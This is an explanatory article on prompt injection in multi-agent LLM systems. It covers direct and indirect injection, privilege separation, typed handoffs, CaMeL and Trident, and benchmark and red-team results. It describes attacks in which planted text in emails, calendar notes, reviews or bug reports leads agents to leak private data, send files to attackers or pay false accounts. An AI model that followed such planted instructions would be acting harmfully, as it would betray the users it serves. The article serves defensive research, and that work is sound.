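# Prompt injection and information flow control in multi-agent LLM pipelines

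## Why one model's output can redirect another

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker plants text where the model will read it, and the model then carries out the attacker's task instead of, or as well as, the user's. The result is a bad answer if the model is a chatbot that can only produce text, but it can be a leaked document or a payment to a stranger if the model has access to a mailbox or a bank account.

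Many systems now chain models so that one reads a web page or an inbox and passes what it finds to another, which decides what to do. This lets an attacker reach a model that never opens the attacker's document. Most research on this problem concerns how to block that route and how much usefulness the system loses as a result.

### Instructions and data arrive together

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. The text it can take in at one time is its context window. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop and lets it act. The program first puts the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request in the window. The model then writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as the calendar function and today's date. Ordinary code runs the function and adds the result to the window.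 The model runs again on the longer text and either writes another call or gives its final answer.

After a few turns, a model's context window holds text from the developer, the user, and whoever wrote the calendar entries. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) writes the basic operation as F(p || d), where F is the model, p is the prompt that states the task, d is the data, and || joins the two strings end to end. Nothing in that operation stops d from containing instructions. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give some parts more authority. But the markers are also text in the same stream, and the training only produces a tendency, which other text can override.

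Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the values to the database separately. Language models don't have separate channels for instructions and data.

In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model, such as a customer trying to talk a shop's chatbot into a large discount. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in an email, a product review or a code comment, and the model reads it while working for someone else. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as one problem, and some cases fall in between, such as when a user innocently pastes in text from an attacker's website. For agents, indirect injection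 is usually the greater worry, since the victim is the user, who may never see the text that did the damage. A jailbreak differs from both because the user is trying to get the model to break its developer's safety rules. Jacob and colleagues also exclude from prompt injection any false information that misleads a model without changing its task, though they accept that it can be harmful.

### Adding a second model

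An assistant with access to its user's calendar and mailbox might split the work between two models. One reads the calendar and writes a summary, and the other receives the summary and sends mail. An outsider could send the user a meeting invitation whose description field contains a request aimed at whatever software reads it.

The request can get into the summary in two ways. The summarizing model may follow it and write what the attacker wants, or it may accurately report that the 3 p.m. entry contains a request for a copy of the contact list. Either way, the mailing model receives the attacker's request from a component whose messages it normally relies on. In Jacob and colleagues' notation, the summary is s = F₁(p₁ || d) and the mailing model computes F₂(p₂ || s). Because s depends on d, s is also untrusted data. This step can repeat down a chain of any length, and some attacks use it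 to spread from agent to agent.

Operating systems faced a similar problem long before language models. A program that parses untrusted input will sometimes be compromised, which is dangerous if it also holds powerful rights. Jacob and colleagues recount that Provos and colleagues described a solution in 2003, called privilege separation. A privileged parent process keeps access to sensitive functions, and unprivileged child processes can reach those functions only through a narrow interface. An attacker who takes over a child can therefore request only what the interface offers.

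The version for language models also divides the work between a decider, which chooses actions and has the tools, and a reader, which processes untrusted data and cannot act. Many papers call them the privileged and the quarantined model, or P-LLM and Q-LLM. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle behind the split, which is that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

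Splitting the roles does not achieve this by itself. The calendar assistant above already had one model that read and another that acted, and the attack still succeeded because the reader could send the decider any text. The protection depends on limiting what the reader can pass to the decider. In the standard form of the design, nothing the reader writes goes back to the decider, which is safe but rules out every task where the decider has to act on what the text contains. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a bug-fixing agent that cannot see bug reports. Other designs limit the decider to a fixed list of actions or, as in the system CaMeL, have it write its whole program before any model reads the untrusted text.

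These designs protect different things, usually described as control flow and data flow. Suppose the user says "send today's schedule to my boss", an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. The control flow is the sequence of actions: read the calendar, then send one email. The data flow is the path the data takes. Calendar entries go into the email body, and the boss's address, which came from the user, goes into the recipient field.

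An injection that makes the assistant send a second email, to the attacker, changes the control flow. One that leaves both steps in place but rewrites the schedule the boss receives works through the data flow. If the assistant fixes its plan before it reads the calendar, an injection there can't add the second email, but it can still alter the body of the first. The harm depends on which of the email's arguments the untrusted data can change. If the user had asked the assistant to send the schedule to whoever organized the 3 p.m. meeting, the address would also come from the calendar, and the assistant could send the schedule to the attacker while following its plan exactly.

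### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the system completes. It is easy to score well on just one of these measures. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, and an agent with no defences may have excellent utility.

Much of the research reports both on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built as a set of simulated workplaces. Each has tools, some invented data and places where an outsider could plausibly have written something, such as the body of an incoming email. A test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the benchmark runs every pairing within a suite. The first release had four suites:

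| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Fixed code scores each run by inspecting the simulated mailbox or account after the agent has finished. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

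Debenedetti and colleagues report three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs of user task and attack in which the agent completes the user's task with no side effects from the attack. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. In 2024 the models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found this unsurprising, since a weak model often fails at the attacker's task even after the injection has worked. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a lack of capability, which is a good reason to report utility alongside it.

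AgentDojo is a limited test of any design with a fixed plan. *AgentDyn* (2026) keeps AgentDojo's structure but sets tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life that force the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. A planner that does well on AgentDojo may do worse on AgentDyn.

### What training a model to resist can do

Instead of redesigning the system, developers can train the model to ignore instructions in data. This lowers the success rate of injections, but the rate may not stay low against a determined attacker.

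In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. One was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while an automated search, in which a language model kept proposing variations on earlier attempts, succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters that screen text before the model sees it, and 71% of the time against the fourth. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers together broke every one.

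Nasr and colleagues' explanation is that training teaches a model to handle attacks like those in the training set, but an attacker can look for others. Image classifiers have the same weakness, and training them against a fixed set of attacks failed in the same way. Training that kept searching for new attacks did make them meaningfully more robust, though only against the kinds of attack included in the search. Training can therefore help, but passing a test does not prove that a defence is sound, because tests can only show that it is broken.

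*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 in which researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH retrained separate versions of a small model on the successes of two automated attack tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The version trained on the larger set resisted new attacks less well. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 for the other version. The sample was small and the researchers had chosen tasks they knew to be vulnerable, but the pattern held in three of their four set-ups. They attributed it at least partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a working trick tends to reword it thousands of times. When they rewarded the tool for finding new techniques and trained the model to check each action against the user's request, off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo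 succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. One of the hardened models also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, 65% against 62%, so its improved resistance did not come from excessive caution.

Evidence on commercial models comes from a large public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI labs and two government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude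 Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Training probably accounts for much of that spread. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, yet Kimi K2's rate was 4.8%. Across all 13 models, the link between capability and resistance was weak and not statistically significant. These rates are also a rough upper bound, because the participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and real attackers rarely have that much information.

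The success rate is much higher than 0.5% when counted by scenario rather than by attempt. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes kept rising throughout the competition, roughly in line with the number of attempts. The attacks that worked on the most resistant model also worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time, and a single template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as evidence of a general weakness in how models follow instructions, and they call for defences in the system around the model as well as in its training.

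Newer models do better on these tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety report a lab publishes with a model) that it had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Adaptive attacks on the model in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the system card. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

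How the text arrives still makes a large difference. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against direct injection in OpenAI's tests and higher ones when the attack came through tools and outside content. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

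Those last numbers show why a low success rate per attempt doesn't guarantee safety. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 63% when p is 0.5% and n is 200. Real attempts are not independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts near-certain success long before the 200th, yet attacks on Opus 4.6 still failed in about a fifth of cases, presumably because some scenarios are much harder than others. The formula therefore overstates the danger, but repeated attempts do raise the chance of success, and an attacker who works by email can make 200 with little effort. Further training can lower p, and separating the reader from the decider limits what the attacker gains when an attempt works.

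## A decider that picks from a fixed list of actions

The surest way to stop untrusted text from choosing an action is to keep it away from the model that chooses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design that does this, the action-selector pattern. A developer writes a list of permitted actions in advance. The model takes the user's request and picks one or sometimes several actions from the list, which ordinary code carries out. The results go to the user and never enter the model's context window.

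Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot with three actions. It can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or point the customer to the settings page for changing a password or the one for changing payment details. The developer needs a language model because customers can phrase these requests in many ways, but the model only translates each request into one of the three actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare it to a "switch" statement, which in many programming languages uses a value to choose among prewritten branches of code.

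The model F takes the developer's prompt p and the request r and outputs an action a = F(p || r). The code runs a only if it is in the fixed list A. The attacker's data d is not an input to F, so changing d cannot change a. This holds even for a model that would follow any injected instruction, because d never enters its context window.

### What the list guarantees

The pattern combines two protections that are easy to confuse. The fixed list prevents any action outside it, whatever the model writes. Because the results of actions are not fed back to the model, untrusted data can't affect which action it picks. If a developer keeps the list but adds that feedback, untrusted data can influence the choice among the listed actions.

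Suppose the chatbot also reads the customer's recent emails before it chooses an action. It now computes F(p || r || d), and anyone who can email the customer may be able to determine which action it picks. The list is then at best as safe as its most harmful action. With the three actions above, the worst result is that the customer lands on the wrong settings page. If the developer has added "cancel the latest order" to the list, a stranger may be able to cancel orders.

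A fixed list of actions can still be unsafe, because harmless actions can combine into something harmful. A decider that chooses among ten actions five times in a row can produce 100,000 different sequences, and nobody will have checked them all. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a command for finding files and a command for moving them are enough to put a private document on a public network drive.

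A listed action can also have blanks for the model to fill, such as a prewritten database query that needs an order number. The list fixes the query but not the number, so a dishonest customer could supply someone else's. Conventional access control can prevent this by letting the chatbot reach only the logged-in customer's records.

The customer's request can itself contain an injection, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter version for a furniture shop. The developer lists complete requests that an honest customer might make. The system compares the incoming message with each one by cosine similarity and runs a listed request if the match is close enough. Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are after a model has turned them into lists of numbers. An attacker may still steer the match to the wrong entry, but every entry is presumably safe to run. A filter that only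 checks whether the message is about furniture is easier to defeat, because an attacker can combine a furniture question with something else.

Either way, the chatbot can't help with anything its developer didn't foresee. This limitation matters more when the task depends on what a document contains. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant asked to move every tax-related PDF to one folder. If the assistant has only a fixed set of commands, file contents never reach the model, so no file can inject instructions into it. But the model also can't judge which PDFs concern tax. The developer would have to build that judgment into the commands, which is the work the user wanted the model to do.

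### Letting restricted answers back in

For the tax files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a separate reader for each file. Each reader can only answer yes or no or pick a category, and the decider acts on these answers without opening the files. An injection in one file can at worst put that file in the wrong place, without affecting how the assistant treats the others.

Jacob and colleagues turn this into a general method called type-directed privilege separation. The reader may send the decider a typed handoff, a message containing only integers, decimal numbers, true/false values and choices from a preset list. (The FIDES system includes a similar suggestion.) The decider's messages to the reader need no restriction. The reader has no control over actions, so an attacker who takes it over can only choose the values in the handoff.

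Jacob and colleagues give a reason for each type. An integer can convey a quantity to the decider but not a command, which needs words. Decimal numbers cover more values but are still only numbers. A true/false value is equivalent to a choice between 0 and 1, so it can't express anything an integer couldn't.

The preset list needs more care because its entries are text, and the decider will read whichever entry the reader picks. The designer therefore has to check every entry for safety beforehand. If a program built the list from the subject lines of incoming emails, an attacker could write an entry by sending an email, and the restriction would not protect the decider.

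Free text has the same problem without any limit, as with the calendar summary that carried an attacker's request to the mailing model. Putting the text into a structured format doesn't help much. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes an email assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. A reader passes its findings to a second agent that can send mail, using a message with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items. The paper argues that this format removes an injection's persuasive framing, which may well weaken some attacks. But the summary and action items are still free text, so the attacker's request can reach the second agent as an action item.

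Short text is also hard to trust. For a coding agent that needs outside documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a reader that converts the documentation into a strict description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The programmer Simon Willison had proposed the split between decider and reader in 2023. In a review of their paper, Willison (2025) doubted that even this description was safe, since a function name can read like a command.

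Jacob and colleagues also let a handoff combine several values, for instance in an array (a list of values of the same type). They cap the length of arrays because a long series of numbers can encode a sentence, which a language model might decode. A single integer with no upper limit could in principle do the same, since it can have any number of digits. *Trident* (2026), a later system that uses similar messages, deals with this by showing the decider a value only if the designer has fixed a finite set of allowed values for it. This rule allows an integer from 0 to 10 but not an email address.

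Software has to enforce all this, because a compromised reader won't follow instructions about format. Most model providers offer a feature called structured outputs, which forces the model's answer to fit a schema, a specification of the permitted fields and types. Where that isn't available, a program can check the finished message against the schema and make the reader try again if it doesn't fit.

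OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, recommends structured outputs between the steps of an agent's workflow. It warns that they greatly reduce the risk but don't fully remove it. The warning is apt because the guide recommends fixed schemas and required field names as well as preset choices, and a schema can require a field without limiting the text in it.

### The calendar agent

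In one of the three agents that Jacob and colleagues built to test their method, a typed handoff feeds a decider that has only two actions. The user asks for a meeting with someone, and the agent exchanges emails with that person until they agree on a time. After each incoming email, the decider picks either "reply", which proposes more times, or "end", which closes the thread and adds the meeting to the calendar.

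In the unprotected version, a single model sees both the email thread and the user's calendar. Limiting the model to a list of two actions does little to protect the calendar, because one action is "reply" and the same model writes the reply. A malicious recipient can ask for the details of other meetings and receive them in an email that the agent was supposed to send anyway.

The protected version divides the work:

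1. The reader receives the email thread and fills in a handoff with two fields. One lists the times the recipient has suggested, each chosen from preset slots such as Friday at 15:00. The other holds a description of the meeting as an opaque variable, a named value the decider can pass on but cannot read.
2. The decider sees the suggested times and the user's calendar, and picks "reply" or "end".
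3. If it picks "reply", it chooses new times that could suit both people. A separate model, isolated from the reader, writes the email around those times.
4. If it picks "end", it adds the meeting to the calendar, and the system copies the description into the entry.

An instruction in the recipient's email now reaches only the reader, which can show the decider only a list of time slots. The attacker can still make the reader report the wrong slots, which could produce a meeting at a bad time. The description also ends up in the user's calendar, where another assistant might read it later, so that assistant has to treat it as untrusted. *Trident* makes this a rule by treating anything an agent wrote during an earlier task as untrusted when a new task starts.

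To test the design, Jacob and colleagues generated one-week calendars for 200 imaginary people and grouped them into 100 pairs. Each calendar had 10 to 30 events, and each event's description contained a marker phrase that stood for private information. A second agent played the recipient, either honestly or as an attacker. A thread counted towards utility if it ended with a meeting that clashed with neither person's calendar. An attack succeeded if the marker phrase appeared in any email from the user's agent.

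The unprotected agent scheduled 90% of meetings correctly and leaked private details in 63% of attacked threads. The protected agent scheduled 91% correctly and leaked no private details. With 100 pairs, the difference in utility is one meeting, so protection did not measurably reduce utility. The zero leak rate covers only event descriptions, because any scheduling agent that proposes a time reveals that the user is free then.

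### Counting the possible messages

If a handoff has only restricted fields, a designer can count the messages a compromised reader could send. For example, a handoff with one true/false field (whether an email asks for a meeting) and one four-way choice (morning, afternoon, evening or no preference) allows 2 × 4 = 8 messages. An attacker with complete control of the reader can send only those eight, so the designer can check what the decider does with each. By comparison, a 100-character summary that uses only spaces and the 26 letters could be any of 27¹⁰⁰ strings, which is more than 10¹⁴³.

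If the reader returns nothing valid and the program reports this to the decider, the failure is one more outcome that the attacker may have caused.

Bits are a convenient measure of these choices because they add when the possibilities multiply. A message with eight possibilities can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Two such messages allow 64 combinations, or 6 bits, and ten allow about a billion, or 30 bits.

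Arrays make the count grow in the same way. In the calendar test, a week of one-hour slots from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. has 63 slots. If the designer limited the reader to three suggestions, it could send 1 + 63 + 63² + 63³ = 254,080 different lists, counting the empty one and allowing repeats. That is about 18 bits, and far too many lists to check by hand. The protection then depends on the type, because every message is a list of times and none gives the decider a new task.

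### Shopping and bug fixing

Jacob and colleagues' other two agents buy products and repair software. Protection reduced attack success to zero in all three cases, but its effect on utility varied:

| Agent | Model | Utility without protection | Utility with protection | Attack success without protection | Attack success with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
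| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. A user describes a product and perhaps a price limit, and the agent searches the store, opens product pages and buys something. WebShop has no customer reviews, so Jacob and colleagues generated some with GPT-4o. For the attack, one review of the product the user wanted contained an instruction telling the agent to leave the page.

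In the protected version, the reader receives each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The decider gets the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page.

Jacob and colleagues tested 500 requests five times each and counted a request as successful if the agent earned full marks in at least three runs. The unprotected agent succeeded on 109 requests (21.8%) and the protected one on 112 (22.4%), which is essentially the same. Both scores are low because the task is hard. An earlier agent that WebShop's creators trained specifically for the task scored 28.7%.

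An attack counted as successful if the agent opened the page of a product it would normally have chosen and then picked something else. Restricting the types doesn't completely prevent this, since an injection could still persuade the reader to give the review containing it a very low score. Using the median limits the effect, because one extreme score among many barely changes it. The design also assumes that the seller's description, which the decider reads in full, is safe. In a marketplace where strangers write the descriptions, the reader would have to process those too.

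The bug-fixing agent needed a more elaborate handoff. Its unprotected version is mini-swe-agent, an existing program in which a model reads a bug report and runs commands in a copy of the code until it has a fix. Anyone can post a bug report on a public project. In the test, the attack was a request to create an unrelated file, placed at the end of the report, and the unprotected agent nearly always complied.

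In the protected version, a reader investigates the report and picks one of about fifty bug categories and one of three sizes of repair. It also lists the regions of code that seem relevant, giving each a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as code that may contain the bug or a test that probably covers it. The file number refers to an index the system built before the run, so the reader can identify a file without writing any text.

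Another model is then given the handoff and a clean copy of the code, but not the bug report. It writes three repair plans, which can be in ordinary English because none of the attacker's words reached the model. A judge that has read the bug report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The decider receives that plan and the handoff, and makes the repair in a fresh copy of the code.

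The tasks were 180 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from public software projects. The unprotected agent fixed 123 and the protected agent fixed 81, so protection reduced the number of successful repairs by about a third.

### Why bug fixing loses more

A shopping agent mostly needs to know how good the reviews are, and a scheduling agent needs to know when someone is free. Numbers and time slots can easily hold those facts. A bug report usually explains what the program did and what it should have done, often with an example. The handoff can give the decider the location and kind of fault, but it has no field for the correct behavior. Jacob and colleagues also attribute the loss to how important natural-language context is in these reports.

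*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, supports this explanation. It tested GPT-5.2 on 232 bugs from the same benchmark. The decider fixed none of them without communication from the reader, but fixed 62.5% when the reader could send hints in ordinary text of at most 100 characters each. An unprotected agent fixed 61.2%. A little free text therefore seems to restore most of the repair performance lost with typed handoffs, although the comparison is rough because the set of bugs was different and the reader could send new hints throughout the repair instead of a single message at the start.

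It also gives up the guarantee. Hu and colleagues assume that an injection short enough to fit in a hint will rarely get past both an injection detector and the decider's own resistance. In their strongest test, the attacker took over the reader every time, and the decider carried out the malicious action in 11 of the 232 cases (4.7%). None of the 11 attacks worked again when repeated five times, so their success may have depended heavily on chance. Longer hints raised both utility and the risk of attack. A 4.7% rate might be acceptable for a coding agent that a person supervises closely, but it is too high for one that can publish code on its own.

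### Letting the decider write the questions

Typed handoffs also take work to design. Jacob and colleagues tested extensively on a separate set of bugs before settling on the fields for the bug-fixing agent, and fields designed for bug reports can't be reused for an unrelated task such as booking hotels.

Part of that work can be automated. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for agents that negotiate with outside agents on a user's behalf. The system converts each incoming message into the fields of a closed, task-specific protocol, and fixed code verifies the result. The system learns the rules for each kind of task from demonstrations, so a developer doesn't have to write them all by hand.

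In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) let the decider choose the format of each answer as it works. Software replaces every untrusted region of the websites the agent browses with a labelled placeholder, such as "user comment". When the decider needs information about a hidden region, it writes a question and specifies the type of answer, which can be a true/false value, a number, a date or a choice from a list. A reader looks at the hidden content and answers in that format. The decider writes the list of choices without having read any untrusted text, so an attacker can't write any of them.

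Nikolić and colleagues built ten test websites with ten tasks each. Half of the tasks required information from hidden regions. Across three models, the protected agents completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks cost less with protection, probably because the agent had less clutter to look at. The team also adapted attacks from WASP, a benchmark of injections against web agents, and none succeeded.

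These were simple tasks on sites that the researchers had designed. On a version of GitLab, a real platform for software projects, the protected agents did slightly worse, but they caught up when the reader could also return text that the user had approved. The method also depends on knowing which parts of a page are untrusted. The researchers labelled these parts by hand for some real sites, which took 15 to 30 rules per site.

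### Putting a limit on the answers

A decider that can keep asking questions can also keep receiving answers, and the number of possible combinations multiplies each time. *Trident* limits the total. Before a task starts, an administrator sets an influence budget, β, and a feedback budget, σ, both measured in bits. A program called the reference monitor then charges the influence budget for each answer before the decider sees it:

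- A yes-or-no answer costs 1 bit.
- A choice among k categories costs log₂ k bits.
- A count from 0 to N costs log₂(N + 1) bits.

The monitor also counts bits for the length of a list and for whether the reader filled in an optional field, since both can convey information. Learning whether a step succeeded uses 1 bit of the feedback budget if hidden data could have affected the outcome. The number of bits depends on how many answers were possible, so a dishonest reader can't reduce it by choosing a particular answer.

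*Trident* proves that an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) observable traces, where a trace is the full record of the decider's proposals, the replies it received and the actions that followed. The proof assumes that the user's input and the models' random choices are fixed, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. If both budgets, β and σ, are zero, nothing the attacker writes can change the trace, which is the same protection that the action-selector pattern provides by giving the decider no feedback.

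Useful work needs much larger budgets. *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks, nearly all of which require the agent to decide part of its plan from untrusted content. Depending on the model, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback. Even 24 bits in total would allow almost 17 million traces. A single wrong yes-or-no answer can cause harm if the decider has a harmful action available.

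The main experiments set the budgets too high to stop anything, so the results came from the system's other protections: the barrier between the decider and the raw text, rules about which actions to allow, and requests for the user's approval. With GPT-4.1, the system completed 54.2% of tasks under attack, and 4.1% of attacks succeeded when the user approved every request. Recalculating those runs with a 32-bit limit on each budget lowered the figures to 49.0% and 3.1%. At that level, the budget provably limits the attacker's influence but stops few additional attacks.

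Restricting the answers seemed to cause few of the agent's failures. In 27 of 48 failed runs reviewed on ReplanInject, the decider chose the wrong record, value or tool. In another 18, the reader answered incorrectly or the decider stopped too soon. Only one run failed because the decider needed text it was not allowed to see. Most of the tasks involved payments, emails, calendars and files, where a number or a choice from a list is often all the decider needs.

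## Writing the plan before untrusted text is read

An email summary is text that won't fit into a number or a choice from a list, but the decider can tell other software where to send it without reading it. Willison (2023) described a design built on this idea in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. CaMeL and several later systems extend it by having the decider write its whole plan before any model reads untrusted text.

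### Passing text on without reading it

Willison's design has a decider, a reader and a controller, which is ordinary software. The controller stores each piece of untrusted text under a name and shows the decider only the name. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

1. The decider asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1.
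2. The decider asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the reader, stores the answer as VAR2 and tells the decider that the summary is ready.
3. The decider asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

VAR1 and VAR2 are opaque variables. An instruction hidden in the email reaches the reader in step 2, and the reader may well follow it. But the reader has no tools, so the worst it can do is write a bad summary. The decider receives neither the email nor the summary, so neither can change what it requests next. Willison allowed one exception, for answers that software can check against a fixed set of categories, and typed handoffs extend that exception.

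The user does see the summary, so data can leak through it. If the reader is given private information along with the attacker's text, an injection could make it hide that information in a link, or in the address of an image that loads without a click. Willison therefore wanted assistants to show only links and images from approved sites. He called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single bug that let untrusted text reach the decider would undo the protection.

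### The right action with the wrong argument

Two years later, CaMeL's designers found another problem. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had missed it. In the designers' example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The decider has the reader extract them, fetches the document and sends it. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the controller will send the document there.

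That run contained only actions the user asked for, in the right order. The opaque variable protected the decider from the attacker's text, but also prevented it from detecting that the address was wrong.

Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that an attacker can supply a false value, such as a bank account number on an invoice, instead of an instruction. If the plan is to pay whatever account is on the invoice, the money goes to the attacker, and a filter that looks for instructions has none to detect.

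In the plan-then-execute pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the system blocks any call that isn't on the list. This doesn't solve the problem either, because the model can still read the results of earlier calls when it fills in the arguments of later ones. That is how the calendar injection could rewrite the schedule sent to the user's boss.

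Willison's decider, by contrast, never reads the results but chooses its actions one at a time. CaMeL combines the two ideas by fixing the plan and hiding the results, and it adds a check on the arguments.

### The parts of CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. CaMeL has five parts.

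**The planner's program.** The planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python, which CaMeL's designers chose because language models already write Python well. For the request about Bob, the program would look roughly like this, with simplified function names:

```
1  notes    = find_meeting_notes("last meeting")
2  doc_name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes, output=text)
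3  address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes, output=email_address)
4  document = fetch_file(doc_name)
5  send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner can refer to `notes` and `address` because it made up those names. Their contents don't exist yet.

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which is ordinary software. Unlike standard Python, this interpreter records which earlier values went into each new one, so it tracks `address` as dependent on `notes`. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Garby and colleagues have since found dependencies that this tracking misses.

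**The reader and its output schema.** The program calls the reader as a function, passing it a question, some data and the required type of answer. In a typed handoff, restricting the answer protects the decider, which reads it. CaMeL's planner doesn't read the answer, so the reader can return a whole paragraph without putting the plan at risk. The schema gives the next line of the program a value it can use, such as an email address instead of a sentence containing one, but it can't guarantee that the address is correct.

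**Capabilities** are tags on each value that record where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from the meeting notes therefore has a tag that lists the notes as a source.

Before the interpreter calls a tool, it checks the call against that tool's policy. In Willison's example, the program may always read the latest email but may send one only if the recipient is trusted. If a call fails the check, the system can block it or ask the user.

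Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, separate the resulting guarantee into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can only follow paths in a program determined by trusted information. The second is that every tool call satisfies the policy, so an agent with an empty policy has only control-flow integrity.

The action selector's model turns the developer's prompt and the user's request into an action, F(p || r). CaMeL's planner turns them into a program, g = F(p || r), which the interpreter then runs on the untrusted data d. An attacker who changes d can't change the program, because d is not an input to F. The attacker can still influence the arguments the program passes to tools and, if the program has branches, which branch runs. The policies have to guard against the harm this could cause.

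### Following the request about Bob

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting", and an outsider who attended that meeting has added an instruction to the notes.

The planner writes its program before anything opens the notes, so the planted instruction can't affect it. This assumes that the request itself is safe. A user who pastes in text from an attacker gives that text the authority of a request, and CaMeL has no defence against this.

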